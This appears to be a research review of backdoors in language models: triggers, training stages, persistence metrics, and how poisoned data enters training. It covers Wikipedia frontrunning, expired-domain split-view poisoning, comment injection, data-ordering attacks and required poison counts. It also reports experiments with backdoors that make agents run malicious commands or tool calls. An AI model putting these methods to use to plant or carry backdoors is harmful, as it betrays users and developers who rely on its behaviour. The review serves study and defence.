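# How training timing and token triggers affect the persistence of backdoors in language models

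## Backdoors, tokens and the stages of training

A backdoor in a language model is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger is usually a word, a phrase or an odd string of characters, and the behaviour it activates is called the payload. Attackers mostly plant backdoors by data poisoning, which means slipping their own texts, or altered copies of other people's, into the model's training data. Each of these texts is called a poisoned example.

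In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a harmless backdoor. The model continues English text in English but switches to German after one particular phrase. To create the poisoned training data, they inserted the phrase at a random point in each of a set of ordinary passages and replaced the next 300 tokens (roughly 200 words) with a German translation. The model is trained to predict the next piece of text, which is always German after the phrase in the poisoned passages but almost never German in the rest of the English data. The phrase is therefore a very good predictor of German, and the model learns this as it learns any other regularity.

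Switching to German is a practical test payload because an abrupt change of language is abnormal at every stage of training and a simple program can detect it. Compliance with harmful requests would be a more worrying payload, but a model halfway through pretraining hasn't yet learned to refuse anything. It will continue a harmful text harmfully with or without the trigger, so researchers can't tell whether the backdoor worked until safety training is over. However, results for German may not carry over to payloads that safety training specifically targets.

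Research on backdoors predates large language models. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained an image classifier to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it bore a small sticker. They also found that a backdoor in a classifier of American signs still cut accuracy by 25% on average after retraining on Swedish signs. Their attacker controlled the whole training process, but *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that poisoning the data was enough, using about 50 poisoned images in a face-recognition training set of around 600,000.

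### Tokens and their embeddings

Before a language model processes text, a fixed program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a vocabulary, so the model receives numbers rather than letters. The vocabulary typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Developers usually build it by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the pair of entries that most often appears together in a large sample of text. Common words therefore end up as single tokens, while rare words remain split into several.

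A trigger's length in characters is a poor guide to its length in tokens. "Window" is probably a single token in an English-heavy vocabulary, while the same word backwards, "wodniw", is most likely several. A capital letter or a leading space can also change how a word is split. This is why researchers often state the size of a trigger in tokens. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses triggers of 3, 10 and 15 tokens, depending on the model. Tokenizers also differ between model families, so the same string can be two tokens in one model and five in another.

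Text is usually split into tokens the same way throughout a single model's training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of development of a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which use the same tokenizer throughout, derived from OpenAI's cl100k. A string that appeared in pretraining is therefore split into the same tokens in fine-tuning, as long as the characters around it don't change the split.

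The model then looks up each token number in a table to get a vector of learned numbers, the token embedding. Training adjusts this table along with all the other weights. "Window" has its own row, but "wodniw" does not, so later layers have to recognise it from the rows of its pieces, which also appear in many other words. A one-token trigger therefore has its own row where the backdoor might be stored, which a longer trigger lacks.

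A token-level backdoor activates when particular tokens are present. Other backdoors respond to a style of writing or a type of sentence structure, so an attacker can activate them without a fixed string.

### The stages of training

One operation recurs in every stage, the gradient step. The training program takes a batch of data and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from what the training data call for. It then computes the gradient, the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, write it in the standard form:

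θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇J(θₖ)

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the loss, ∇J for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. (Optimizers in practical use, such as AdamW, rescale the gradient first. The learning rate still multiplies the result.)

A learning-rate schedule sets how the learning rate changes over a training run. When Ettinger and colleagues pretrained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, they raised the rate over the first 2,000 steps to a peak of 3×10⁻⁴, then lowered it along a smooth curve to a tenth of that. The run used 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, which comes to nearly 1.5 million steps. A poisoned document of 1,680 tokens, the average in the gibberish experiments of Souly and colleagues, would make up only about 0.04% of such a batch. The same rescaled gradient moves the weights ten times as far at the peak of the schedule as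 at its end, so the early and late parts of a normal run differ in step size as well as in order.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model predicts the next token across an enormous mixed corpus, which for Olmo 3 includes web pages, academic PDFs and code repositories. Most of the text is natural, and much of it comes from sources that strangers can write to.

Mid-training comes next and keeps the next-token objective, but uses a smaller and more selective data mixture. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. Ettinger and colleagues then added a long-document stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens to increase how much text the model can take in at once. The boundaries between stages are partly a matter of convention. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats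 mid-training as a separate stage with a refined data mixture and a falling learning rate, while *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) also describes an annealing phase within pretraining, in which developers typically switch to high-quality data. Liu and colleagues define continued pretraining as the limiting case of mid-training in which the mixture contains no general data.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts paired with example answers, and the loss again measures how well the model predicts each answer token by token. Preference training uses a prompt with two answers, one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method used in Olmo 3, takes gradient steps that make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts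 at a prompt, so it doesn't need a written answer to copy. A scoring procedure rates the attempts, for example by running tests on code or checking the result of a sum, and the gradient step makes the well-scored attempts more likely.

This order is common but not universal. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a variant with RL directly from the base model, skipping SFT and DPO. They deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in mid-training, so an Olmo 3 model has trained on assistant-style text well before SFT begins. A phrase like "poisoned during fine-tuning" therefore specifies the kind of data less precisely than it seems to.

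### Measuring a backdoor

Three rates describe a backdoor at a given moment. In the German example, Souly and colleagues define them as follows:

- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of outputs on prompts with the trigger in which the model switches to German.
- Clean accuracy is the share of outputs on prompts without the trigger in which it does not switch.
- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of outputs on prompts with a similar but wrong phrase in which it does not switch.

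The last of these detects backdoors that respond to too many phrases, which the other two can miss. A model that switched to German after any strange phrase could have perfect ASR and near-perfect clean accuracy, since ordinary prompts contain few strange phrases. Its backdoor would be much cruder than the attacker intended, and a tester could find it by accident.

Backdoors vary in how exactly the input must match the trigger. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) poisoned a small model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, using a trigger of three ordinary words. The model called negative reviews positive 99% of the time when they ended with the whole phrase, and 21% of the time when they ended with only one of the three words. Even that 21% overstates the effect of the single word, because a model fine-tuned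 without poison mislabelled about 10% of the negative reviews. ASR should therefore be compared with an unpoisoned model's error rate when the payload is something a normal model sometimes does by mistake. This hardly matters for the switch to German, which a normal model is unlikely to make by mistake.

Some payloads need a different measure. Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger, then compared the perplexity of outputs with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and they counted an increase of more than 50 per token as a successful attack. The increase in perplexity isn't a percentage and can't be used as an ASR.

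Persistence is how well a backdoor survives later training. Cui and colleagues measure it by dividing the attack success rate (ASR) after that training by the ASR when the attacker first implanted the backdoor. If ASR falls from 80% to 20%, persistence is 20/80, or 25%.

The persistence ratio is useful but easy to misread unless the ASR is reported with it. In one experiment, Cui and colleagues implanted a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly. It worked on 49% of triggered inputs before a round of clean fine-tuning and 53% after. They list its persistence as 100%, evidently capping the ratio, which is slightly higher. In another model, a backdoor with a specially chosen trigger fell from 100% to 91%, for a persistence of 91%. The first backdoor has the higher persistence, even though it fails on about half of triggered inputs and the second fails on about one in eleven.

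A claim about persistence also needs to describe the training between poisoning and measurement. Clean training uses data with no poisoned examples, and most of that data is unrelated to the payload. Contradicting fine-tuning is a harsher kind of clean training, with examples that directly teach the opposite of the payload. For the German backdoor, Souly and colleagues used questions in German with answers in English. The amount of training matters too. In their pretraining runs, one backdoor's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so which backdoor was more persistent depends on when they are measured.

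### What "timing" can mean

"Late poisoning works better" could mean that a model learns a backdoor more readily late in training, or that more of the backdoor remains when training ends. Ease of learning and persistence are both separate from when the model was trained on the poisoned data.

The order of the training data determines when the model sees the poisoned examples, and an experimenter can set that order. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues placed them at the start, at the end, or evenly throughout the data.

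The more easily a model learns a backdoor at a given stage of training, the fewer poisoned examples, or gradient steps on them, it needs to reach a given attack success rate (ASR). To isolate the effect of training stage, Souly and colleagues took three checkpoints of Pythia, an open model whose developers published its intermediate states, from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into a run of 143,000. They trained each on the same quantity of poisoned data at the same learning rate and measured ASR throughout. If the learning rates had differed, the comparison would have mixed the effect of training stage with the effect of step size.

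The only way to find out how long a backdoor lasts is to keep training the model and measuring the attack success rate (ASR).

An experiment that measures ASR only at the end of training cannot separate how well the model learned the backdoor from how much of it survived later training. For example, early poisoning might raise ASR to 90% before clean data reduce it to 30%, while late poisoning raises it to only 60% but has no training after it. Late poisoning then has twice the final ASR, even though the model learned the backdoor better from early poisoning. A low final ASR after early poisoning could also mean that the model never learned the backdoor. Distinguishing between forgetting and failure to learn requires measuring ASR right after the last poisoned example.

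There is some reason to expect that the timing of exposure affects learning in general. Liu and colleagues introduced code at different points in the training of small models. They found that an early start worked well with a large share of code, that a late start called for a smaller share, and that raising the share later could not make up for a late start. They suggest a "plasticity window", a period in which the model's internal representations are still malleable. But they used unpoisoned code and measured loss on whole domains. Learning a backdoor means learning one narrow association, which may not follow the same pattern.

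The timing discussed here is when poisoned data appears in training, which is separate from whether a trigger refers to time. Some backdoors respond to a date in the prompt, or to mentions of events that happened after the model's release; Souly and colleagues mention the latter in their survey of trigger types. In these cases, time is part of the input. An attacker could plant such a trigger at any stage from early pretraining to the end of fine-tuning, so knowing the trigger would not tell us when the model saw the poisoned data, how easily it learned from it, or how long the backdoor lasted.

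## How an attacker can influence when poisoned data is seen

Most attackers cannot choose where in a training run their poisoned examples appear. Some can choose the stage, and a few can choose the exact step, depending on which part of the process they can access.

| Attacker | What they control | Can they choose the stage? | Can they choose the position within it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web author | Text on public pages | Hardly: mostly pretraining | No, if the developer shuffles |
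| Supplier of fine-tuning data | Some of the prompts and answers | Yes | No, if the developer shuffles |
| Publisher of an altered model | Their own training run, or the weights themselves | Yes | Yes, but others may train the model further |
| Controller of the training system | Storage, data loading or training code | Yes | Yes |

A web author has the least control over timing. Developers normally shuffle a pretraining corpus, so Souly and colleagues simulated this attacker by scattering poisoned documents at random through their main pretraining runs. Shuffling spreads a few hundred documents fairly evenly. If a corpus contains 250 poisoned documents, about 95% of shuffles put between 110 and 140 of them in the second half of the run, and the chance that all 250 land in the last tenth is 1 in 10²⁵⁰. Experiments that put all the poison at the start or end of pretraining can show how models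 learn and forget, but a web author can't arrange that timing.

A web author might be able to influence which training stage uses a page by choosing its subject. Olmo 3's mid-training mixture emphasizes mathematics, so a page of worked solutions probably has a better chance of being included than a travel blog. This is an inference from the published recipe and has not been tested as an attack.

Suppliers of fine-tuning data know which stage of training their examples will reach. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get this data from outside contractors, whom attackers could infiltrate, though they add that the feasibility of this is less studied than that of web poisoning. Fine-tuning data for assistants such as ChatGPT also includes examples that users submitted, according to *LLM Security* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences. If the developer shuffles the data, neither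 contractors nor users control the order in which the model sees their examples. The date of delivery would matter only if the developer trained on each delivery as it came in.

Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them its weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate route of attack. The customer supplies the whole dataset and knows that the model will train on it after the company's safety training, but the company still runs the fine-tuning.

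Someone who publishes an altered model has much more control over training. *BEEAR* (2024), which proposes a way to remove backdoors, includes an attacker who fine-tunes Llama-2-7B-Chat on 107 harmful instructions. Half carry a trigger and a harmful answer, and the rest have no trigger and keep the original model's safe answer. This attacker can choose the order of the examples, the learning rate and the number of passes, and can measure the attack success rate before releasing the model. Their main timing problem is whether the backdoor will survive fine-tuning by people who download the model, which they cannot control.

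### Catching a dataset snapshot

Web text enters a dataset only if it is online when someone copies it, so an attacker who publishes on the web can time when poisoned text appears. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this.

In frontrunning, the attacker edits a page just before a scheduled snapshot of the site. Wikipedia is the main example. It forbids crawlers on the live site but publishes a snapshot of the whole English encyclopedia twice a month. Editors revert most vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random moment would probably be gone before the next snapshot. But the programs that made the snapshots copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could predict fairly well when they would reach each one. A malicious edit that is live when the article is copied stays in that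 snapshot permanently, even if an editor reverts it soon afterwards.

Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves. They took 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history, measured how long reverted edits had lasted, and combined this with the error in their predictions of snapshot times. For each article they multiplied two quantities and then averaged over all articles:

share of edits captured = average of [edit made in time (1 or 0) × probability that nobody reverts it before the snapshot]

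An earlier edit is more likely to be in time but gives editors longer to revert it. With the best timing, the estimate for English Wikipedia was 6.5% of articles.

The researchers made several assumptions that lower the 6.5% estimate. They counted an edit as in time only if it came before the earliest moment the snapshot could have reached the article and lasted until the latest such moment. They also allowed only one attempt per article. Other assumptions raise the estimate, because they ignored bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, and they picked the best timing with hindsight. They expected these limits to keep a real attacker below 6.5%. The figure is more useful as the chance that a single well-timed edit gets into the snapshot than as the share of Wikipedia that anyone could poison at once. The same method gave between 0.95% and 25.3% for Wikipedias in other languages, with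 a median of 8.2%. Many of these are smaller, so copying them takes less time and is easier to predict.

Split-view poisoning exploits datasets that consist of a list of web addresses. For many image datasets, the maintainer publishes links and captions, and each user downloads the pictures. If a listed domain expires, an attacker can buy it and put up different pictures, which later users will download even though the maintainer never saw them. The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the data, since they can hold the domain for as long as they pay for it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images, for $60 a year. When COYO-700M came out, domains that cost less than $1,000 in total already accounted for 0.1% of its images, because collecting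 the links had taken nearly a year.

They found no sign that anyone had already carried out the attack. To defend against split-view poisoning, they proposed that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. This stops the attack but also discards files that have changed harmlessly. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Against frontrunning, they suggested copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot so that it includes trusted editors' reversions. On English Wikipedia, extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

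Neither attack lets the attacker control when the model sees the poison during training. The timing of the attack determines whether the poison enters the dataset, but the developer then filters, mixes and shuffles the text. An edit made a minute before a snapshot could appear in the first or last batch of a training run.

### From a web page to a training corpus

Poisoned text that is captured in a snapshot may still not be used in training, because developers discard most of what crawlers collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much poisoned text would remain. It focuses on text posted in public comment sections, partly because Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. A comment can stay on a page for years, so an attacker who posts comments has less need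 to predict when a crawler will visit.

They started from real pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of Dolma 3, and replaced existing comments in their own copies with short poisoned questions and answers. Then they ran the pages through the same kinds of tools that the developers of Dolma 3 used:

1. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments.
2. The program that extracts the main text from a page kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments.
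3. Filters for length, repetition, language and quality kept 5.5% of the pages that remained.

Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, or roughly one success in 750 attempts. An attacker would therefore need to try about 190,000 pages to place the 250 poisoned documents that sufficed in the gibberish experiments of Souly and colleagues. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting. The filters removed most pages with or without the poison, and pages with their original comments survived only slightly more often than poisoned ones, at 7.2%.

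This estimate may be too high. It assumes that an attacker can post on every page with comments, but in Graf and colleagues' breakdown of comment platforms, only about 23% of such pages let people post without an account. For an attacker who doesn't create accounts, the chance of inclusion falls to about 0.03% if those pages pass the later steps at the same rate, and the same 250 documents would take more than 800,000 attempts. Moderators and spam filters would stop some of these. The comparison with 250 documents is also inexact, because Souly and colleagues wrote each poisoned document whole, with hundreds of tokens of gibberish, while the poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words on a page of other text. Graf and colleagues tested only one developer's filters, and they simulated all their injections to avoid harming real websites.

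Some developers use a language model to paraphrase web pages into cleaner prose before training. This can preserve a document's meaning but destroy the exact tokens that a token-level backdoor depends on. Graf and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase poisoned pages that had passed the filters. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, but random characters meant to teach a gibberish payload survived in only 1.2%. In a third attack, which paired a trigger with harmful answers, the content survived in 70% of documents and the trigger string in 6.7%.

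They also considered adverts, which let outsiders put content on many websites at once, but ruled them out as a way to insert poisoned data. They found no text adverts among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. The archive stores pages before any scripts run, and most adverts are loaded by scripts.

To test whether poison affects a model once it is in the training data, Graf and colleagues pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with claims that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The bias had no trigger, so it wasn't a backdoor. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence that favoured the attacker's company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. When poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model did so 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for an unpoisoned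 model. Clean SFT then reduced this gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6 in the largest model, but only from 18.6 to 7.4 in the smallest.

### Backdoors from the order of clean data

An attacker inside the training system can choose exactly when the model sees each example, and may not need poisoned examples at all. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2021) assumes an attacker who controls which training examples reach the model and when. Malicious code in the operating system, a disk, the storage manager or the random-sampling software could give an attacker this control.

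Order matters because each gradient step changes the weights at which the training program computes the next gradient. For n batches, a standard approximation of the final weights is:

θₙ₊₁ ≈ θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Jⱼ(θ₁) + η² Σⱼ Σₖ ∇²Jⱼ(θ₁) ∇Jₖ(θ₁)

Jⱼ is the loss on batch j, ∇²Jⱼ describes how that batch's gradient changes as the weights move, and the inner sum covers only the batches k that came before j. The first sum is the same in any order, but the double sum depends on which batches came first. Because the double sum is multiplied by η², order matters more when the learning rate is high.

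Shumailov and colleagues first used the order of training data to damage models. They ranked examples by loss and fed them to an image classifier in a skewed order. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, changing only the order of whole batches cut test accuracy from about 90% to between 78% and 80%. Regrouping the examples so that each batch held pictures with similar losses cut accuracy to the level of random guessing. A single epoch (one pass through the data) in a bad order early in training left accuracy 3% lower even 90 epochs later.

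Planting a backdoor takes more than a new order. The attacker first works out the gradient that a batch of poisoned examples would produce, then searches the clean data for a batch with a similar gradient:

minimise ‖∇J(poisoned batch) − ∇J(clean batch)‖

A batch affects a training step only through its gradient. If a clean batch's gradient is close to a poisoned batch's, the clean batch moves the weights almost as the poisoned one would, and the model learns to respond to a trigger that never appeared in its training data. Shumailov and colleagues sampled 300 random clean batches each time and kept the one whose gradient matched best. Some examples can repeat and others drop out, so the attack changes which data the model trains on as well as their order. The attack fails if no combination of clean examples pushes the weights in the required direction.

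The attack was tested on VGG-16, an image network, using CIFAR-10 and two triggers that each altered 30% of the picture. After normal training, the network put about 11% of triggered images in the attacker's chosen class, close to chance for ten classes. Ordinary poisoning, with altered images and labels, raised this to over 99%. Training on clean batches chosen to imitate a flag-like pattern raised it to 91% when the attacker could compute gradients on the model itself. An attacker who had to use a substitute model, trained alongside on the same data, reached 56%, or 68% with larger batches. For a trigger of nine white lines, the figures were only 34% and 18%. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

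The attack seems to need few batches, though exactly how few is unclear. Shumailov and colleagues describe mixing up to 20 chosen batches into every 50,000 ordinary examples for ten epochs, then injecting 80 more in a row, and say most models converged after 3 to 5. However, the caption to their main results gives 10 batches after normal training. In a related test that aimed to change the label of one particular image, two networks converged in 3 to 5 batches, but VGG-16 took about 50. The runs ended with the chosen batches, so the success rates don't show whether the backdoor would survive further clean training.

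There is much less evidence for text. Shumailov and colleagues tried the attack on a small classifier that sorts news items by topic, with 50 commas as the trigger. After normal training, the classifier put 16% of triggered items in the target class. When the attacker chose the clean batches, this rose to 69% with access to the model and 58% with a substitute model. With batches four times as large, the figures were 5% and 3%. The classifier averages the embeddings of all the words in an item and passes the average through two simple layers, so adding 50 commas directly shifts the input to those layers. A large language model processes tokens in order and generates text, so this experiment is weak evidence on whether clean batches could give it a backdoor.

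The compute required is another obstacle. An attacker repeating the search during Olmo 3's pretraining would have to compute gradients for 300 candidate batches, each with about 4 million tokens, for every batch they replaced. Someone with that much access could more easily insert poisoned examples or change the weights. The main advantage of using clean data is that anyone inspecting the dataset would find nothing wrong.

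More recent work on data order has studied other effects. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) placed a short, adversarially chosen sequence at the front of a training set of 60,000 examples. This modestly reduced accuracy, but the model continued to learn. The experiment did not involve a backdoor. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) focuses more on accidents than on attackers. It argues that when one model prepares training data for another, optimisation could come to exploit the order of examples without anyone intending it. It recommends that an independent process randomise the order.

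*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes a way to check that a developer used a random data order. The developer must derive the seed for the shuffle from the dataset itself, so changing even one bit of the data produces a completely different order. An outside verifier can then test whether the training run followed that order, although the test can only tell whether an example appeared in the right segment of the run, not at the exact step. This makes it much harder for a developer to choose an order for its effect on the model. It would not stop a web author or data supplier from poisoning the model, because their poison is already in the dataset and a certified shuffle would spread it through the run.

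## The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs

Experiments on timing have to hold the number of poisoned examples fixed. If late poisoning with 500 examples works and early poisoning with 100 fails, the number alone could explain the difference. The number also has to be one at which timing could affect ASR. With far too few poisoned examples ASR stays near zero, and with far too many it reaches nearly 100%, no matter when the model sees them. Choosing the number requires knowing how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs, and whether that grows with the amount of clean data.

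Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker could poison a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. They tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents could create a backdoor regardless of the amount of training data.

The experiment used models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each pretrained from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the best ratio for a fixed computing budget. The two smaller models were also trained on half and double that amount. Each of these eight combinations received 100, 250 or 500 documents, placed at random positions in the training data, that were poisoned to make the model produce gibberish when triggered. Every version was run with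 three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size. Perplexity per token rose by more than 200 after the trigger, well above the threshold of 50. With 100 documents, it failed. The share of poison in the largest model's data was tiny:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

For the 600-million-parameter model on its standard dataset, the same documents made up 0.0035%, about 22 times as much. The backdoors also appeared at similar stages of the runs, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents. This pattern was clearest in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

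Model size and dataset size mostly grew together in this experiment. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. The runs on half and double the data are the best check, because they vary the clean data fourfold at a fixed model size. But they used at most 40 tokens per parameter, whereas the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on about 850. Nobody has shown that 250 poisoned documents would suffice at that ratio.

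The experiment places the minimum for this gibberish payload between 100 and 250 documents, but other payloads can need far more. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 2,500 documents made an agent run a malicious command on only 1.4% of prompts after clean post-training, even with 32 attempts at each prompt.

### Spacing and density

The same number of poisoned examples can reach a model in a few concentrated batches or in many sparse ones. Souly and colleagues used the German backdoor to compare these arrangements. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia from its halfway checkpoint, with 1,024 passages in each batch. They varied the share of poisoned passages in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often poisoned batches occurred (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

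At a given density, the model needed about the same number of poisoned passages to learn the backdoor whether the poisoned batches came one after another or with four clean batches between them. Wider spacing only increased the number of training steps needed to reach that number.

Density had a clearer effect. The model needed more poisoned passages when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that this is because a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. About 1,000 poisoned passages are spread over ten steps at 10% density, but take up only two steps at 50%. "Sequential" can't mean uninterrupted here, since clean batches between the poisoned ones didn't hinder the backdoor.

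A likely reason is that each step follows the average gradient of its batch. Hundreds of passages that teach the same association push the weights in much the same direction, and the optimizer's rescaling limits how far a strong push can move them. The number of steps isn't the only factor, though, because denser batches needed slightly fewer. If only the number of passages mattered, a batch five times as dense would cut the number of steps to a fifth, and the actual reduction was far less than that.

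This limit hardly affects an attacker who posts on the web. If a developer shuffles 250 documents into the nearly 1.5 million batches of a run like Olmo 3's, the chance that at least two of them share a batch is about 2%. Almost every document therefore gets its own gradient step, and the number of poisoned documents is effectively the number of poisoned steps. The difference between documents and steps matters for experiments that pack poison into a short block to study timing, because packing can raise the number of examples needed.

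### Fine-tuning and the fitted curves

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the dataset. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the ASR that a given number of poisoned examples produced. They also gave GPT-3.5-turbo the German backdoor through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The backdoor passed 80% ASR with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in all.

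The number of poisoned examples needed was much more sensitive to the learning rate. In the German experiment with 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 90 poisoned examples at the lowest learning rate and 20 at a rate 16 times higher.

To describe these trends, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for simple formulas that fit the data. With β for the amount of poison and n for the size of the dataset, it produced:

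Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

GPT-3.5-turbo: ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Pythia: ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

In the first formula, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero as β grows, so n raised to its exponent approaches 1 and dataset size stops mattering. Solving for β shows that the number of poisoned examples needed for a given ASR grows extremely slowly, roughly as log log n. For 80% ASR, the Llama formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000.

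The Pythia formula doesn't contain n. Its β evidently counts fully poisoned batches, although the definition refers to samples. The formula reaches 90% at β = 4. In the experiments that poisoned different checkpoints, four such batches, or 4,096 passages, were enough for a high ASR.

Souly and colleagues warn that many functions look alike over the range they studied. Adding or removing a few data points, or allowing the program different mathematical operations, can produce a different equation. The published coefficients are rounded too coarsely for exact predictions. When n is 1,000, the GPT-3.5-turbo formula reaches 80% at 32 poisoned examples, well below the 50 to 90 that the actual runs needed. The published base of 0.9 could be a rounded 0.94, which would give 54. The formulas are reasonable evidence that the required count grows slowly over the tested range, but they are a poor basis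 for extrapolating to a dataset thousands of times larger.

In an independent experiment, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. It fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to add a malicious tool call whenever the date in its prompt reached a chosen year. The 161 runs used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones, and a backdoor counted as installed at 90% ASR. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even though nearly half the examples in some of those runs were poisoned. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

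Near the threshold, chance had a large influence on the ASR. Four runs with the same data but different seeds ended with almost identical training losses, but their ASRs ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A researcher who compared early and late poisoning with one run each could easily mistake this variation for an effect of timing.

The benign examples also taught the model to withhold the payload when the trigger was absent. When there were at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors activated on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, only 7 of 27 did.

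The poison rate still affects how much poisoning damages a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that perplexity on clean text increases roughly as a power of the poison rate. They used higher rates than most backdoor studies and did not measure attack success rate.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In these experiments, extra clean data had little effect on whether a model learned the payload. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which the model needed clean data to learn the payload.

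Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from data that don't visibly show it. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer only in German, then had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. They kept only plain lists of integers, so the poisoned examples contained no German. For the clean examples, the same model wrote similar lists for other users without the German instruction. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the lists and asked it ordinary conversational questions.

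After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German. Adding 100,000 clean lists to the same 5,000 made it answer in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names. Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because the 5,000 poisoned lists alone still gave 0% after as many steps as the large mixture. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones gave at most 4%. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero when all were clean or all were poisoned, and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned.

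The clean data had to resemble the poisoned examples. The rate fell to 0% when general instructions and answers replaced all the clean number lists. Removing the names, which left nothing to distinguish a poisoned prompt from a clean one, also reduced the rate to 0% in every setting tested.

An experiment with bird names gave a similar result without subliminal learning. In the poisoned examples, Michael received outdated bird names from a 19th-century book, while in the clean examples other users received current names. With 600 poisoned examples alone, at most 10% of the model's answers to general questions from Michael showed a 19th-century persona. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9%. That figure is probably too high because the language model that scored the answers was lenient. A human rater checked 220 answers it had marked as positive in related runs and found a coherent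 persona in only 55.5%.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a toy model based on ridge regression, a way of fitting data that penalises large coefficients. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list) always appears together with the trigger (the name), so either could account for the trait. Let θ be the strength of the trait in the poisoned examples, and let b_task and b_trig be the parts that the student attributes to the task and the trigger. Leaving out random noise, the student minimises:

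n_p(θ − b_task − b_trig)² + q·n_c·b_task² + a·b_task² + c·b_trig²

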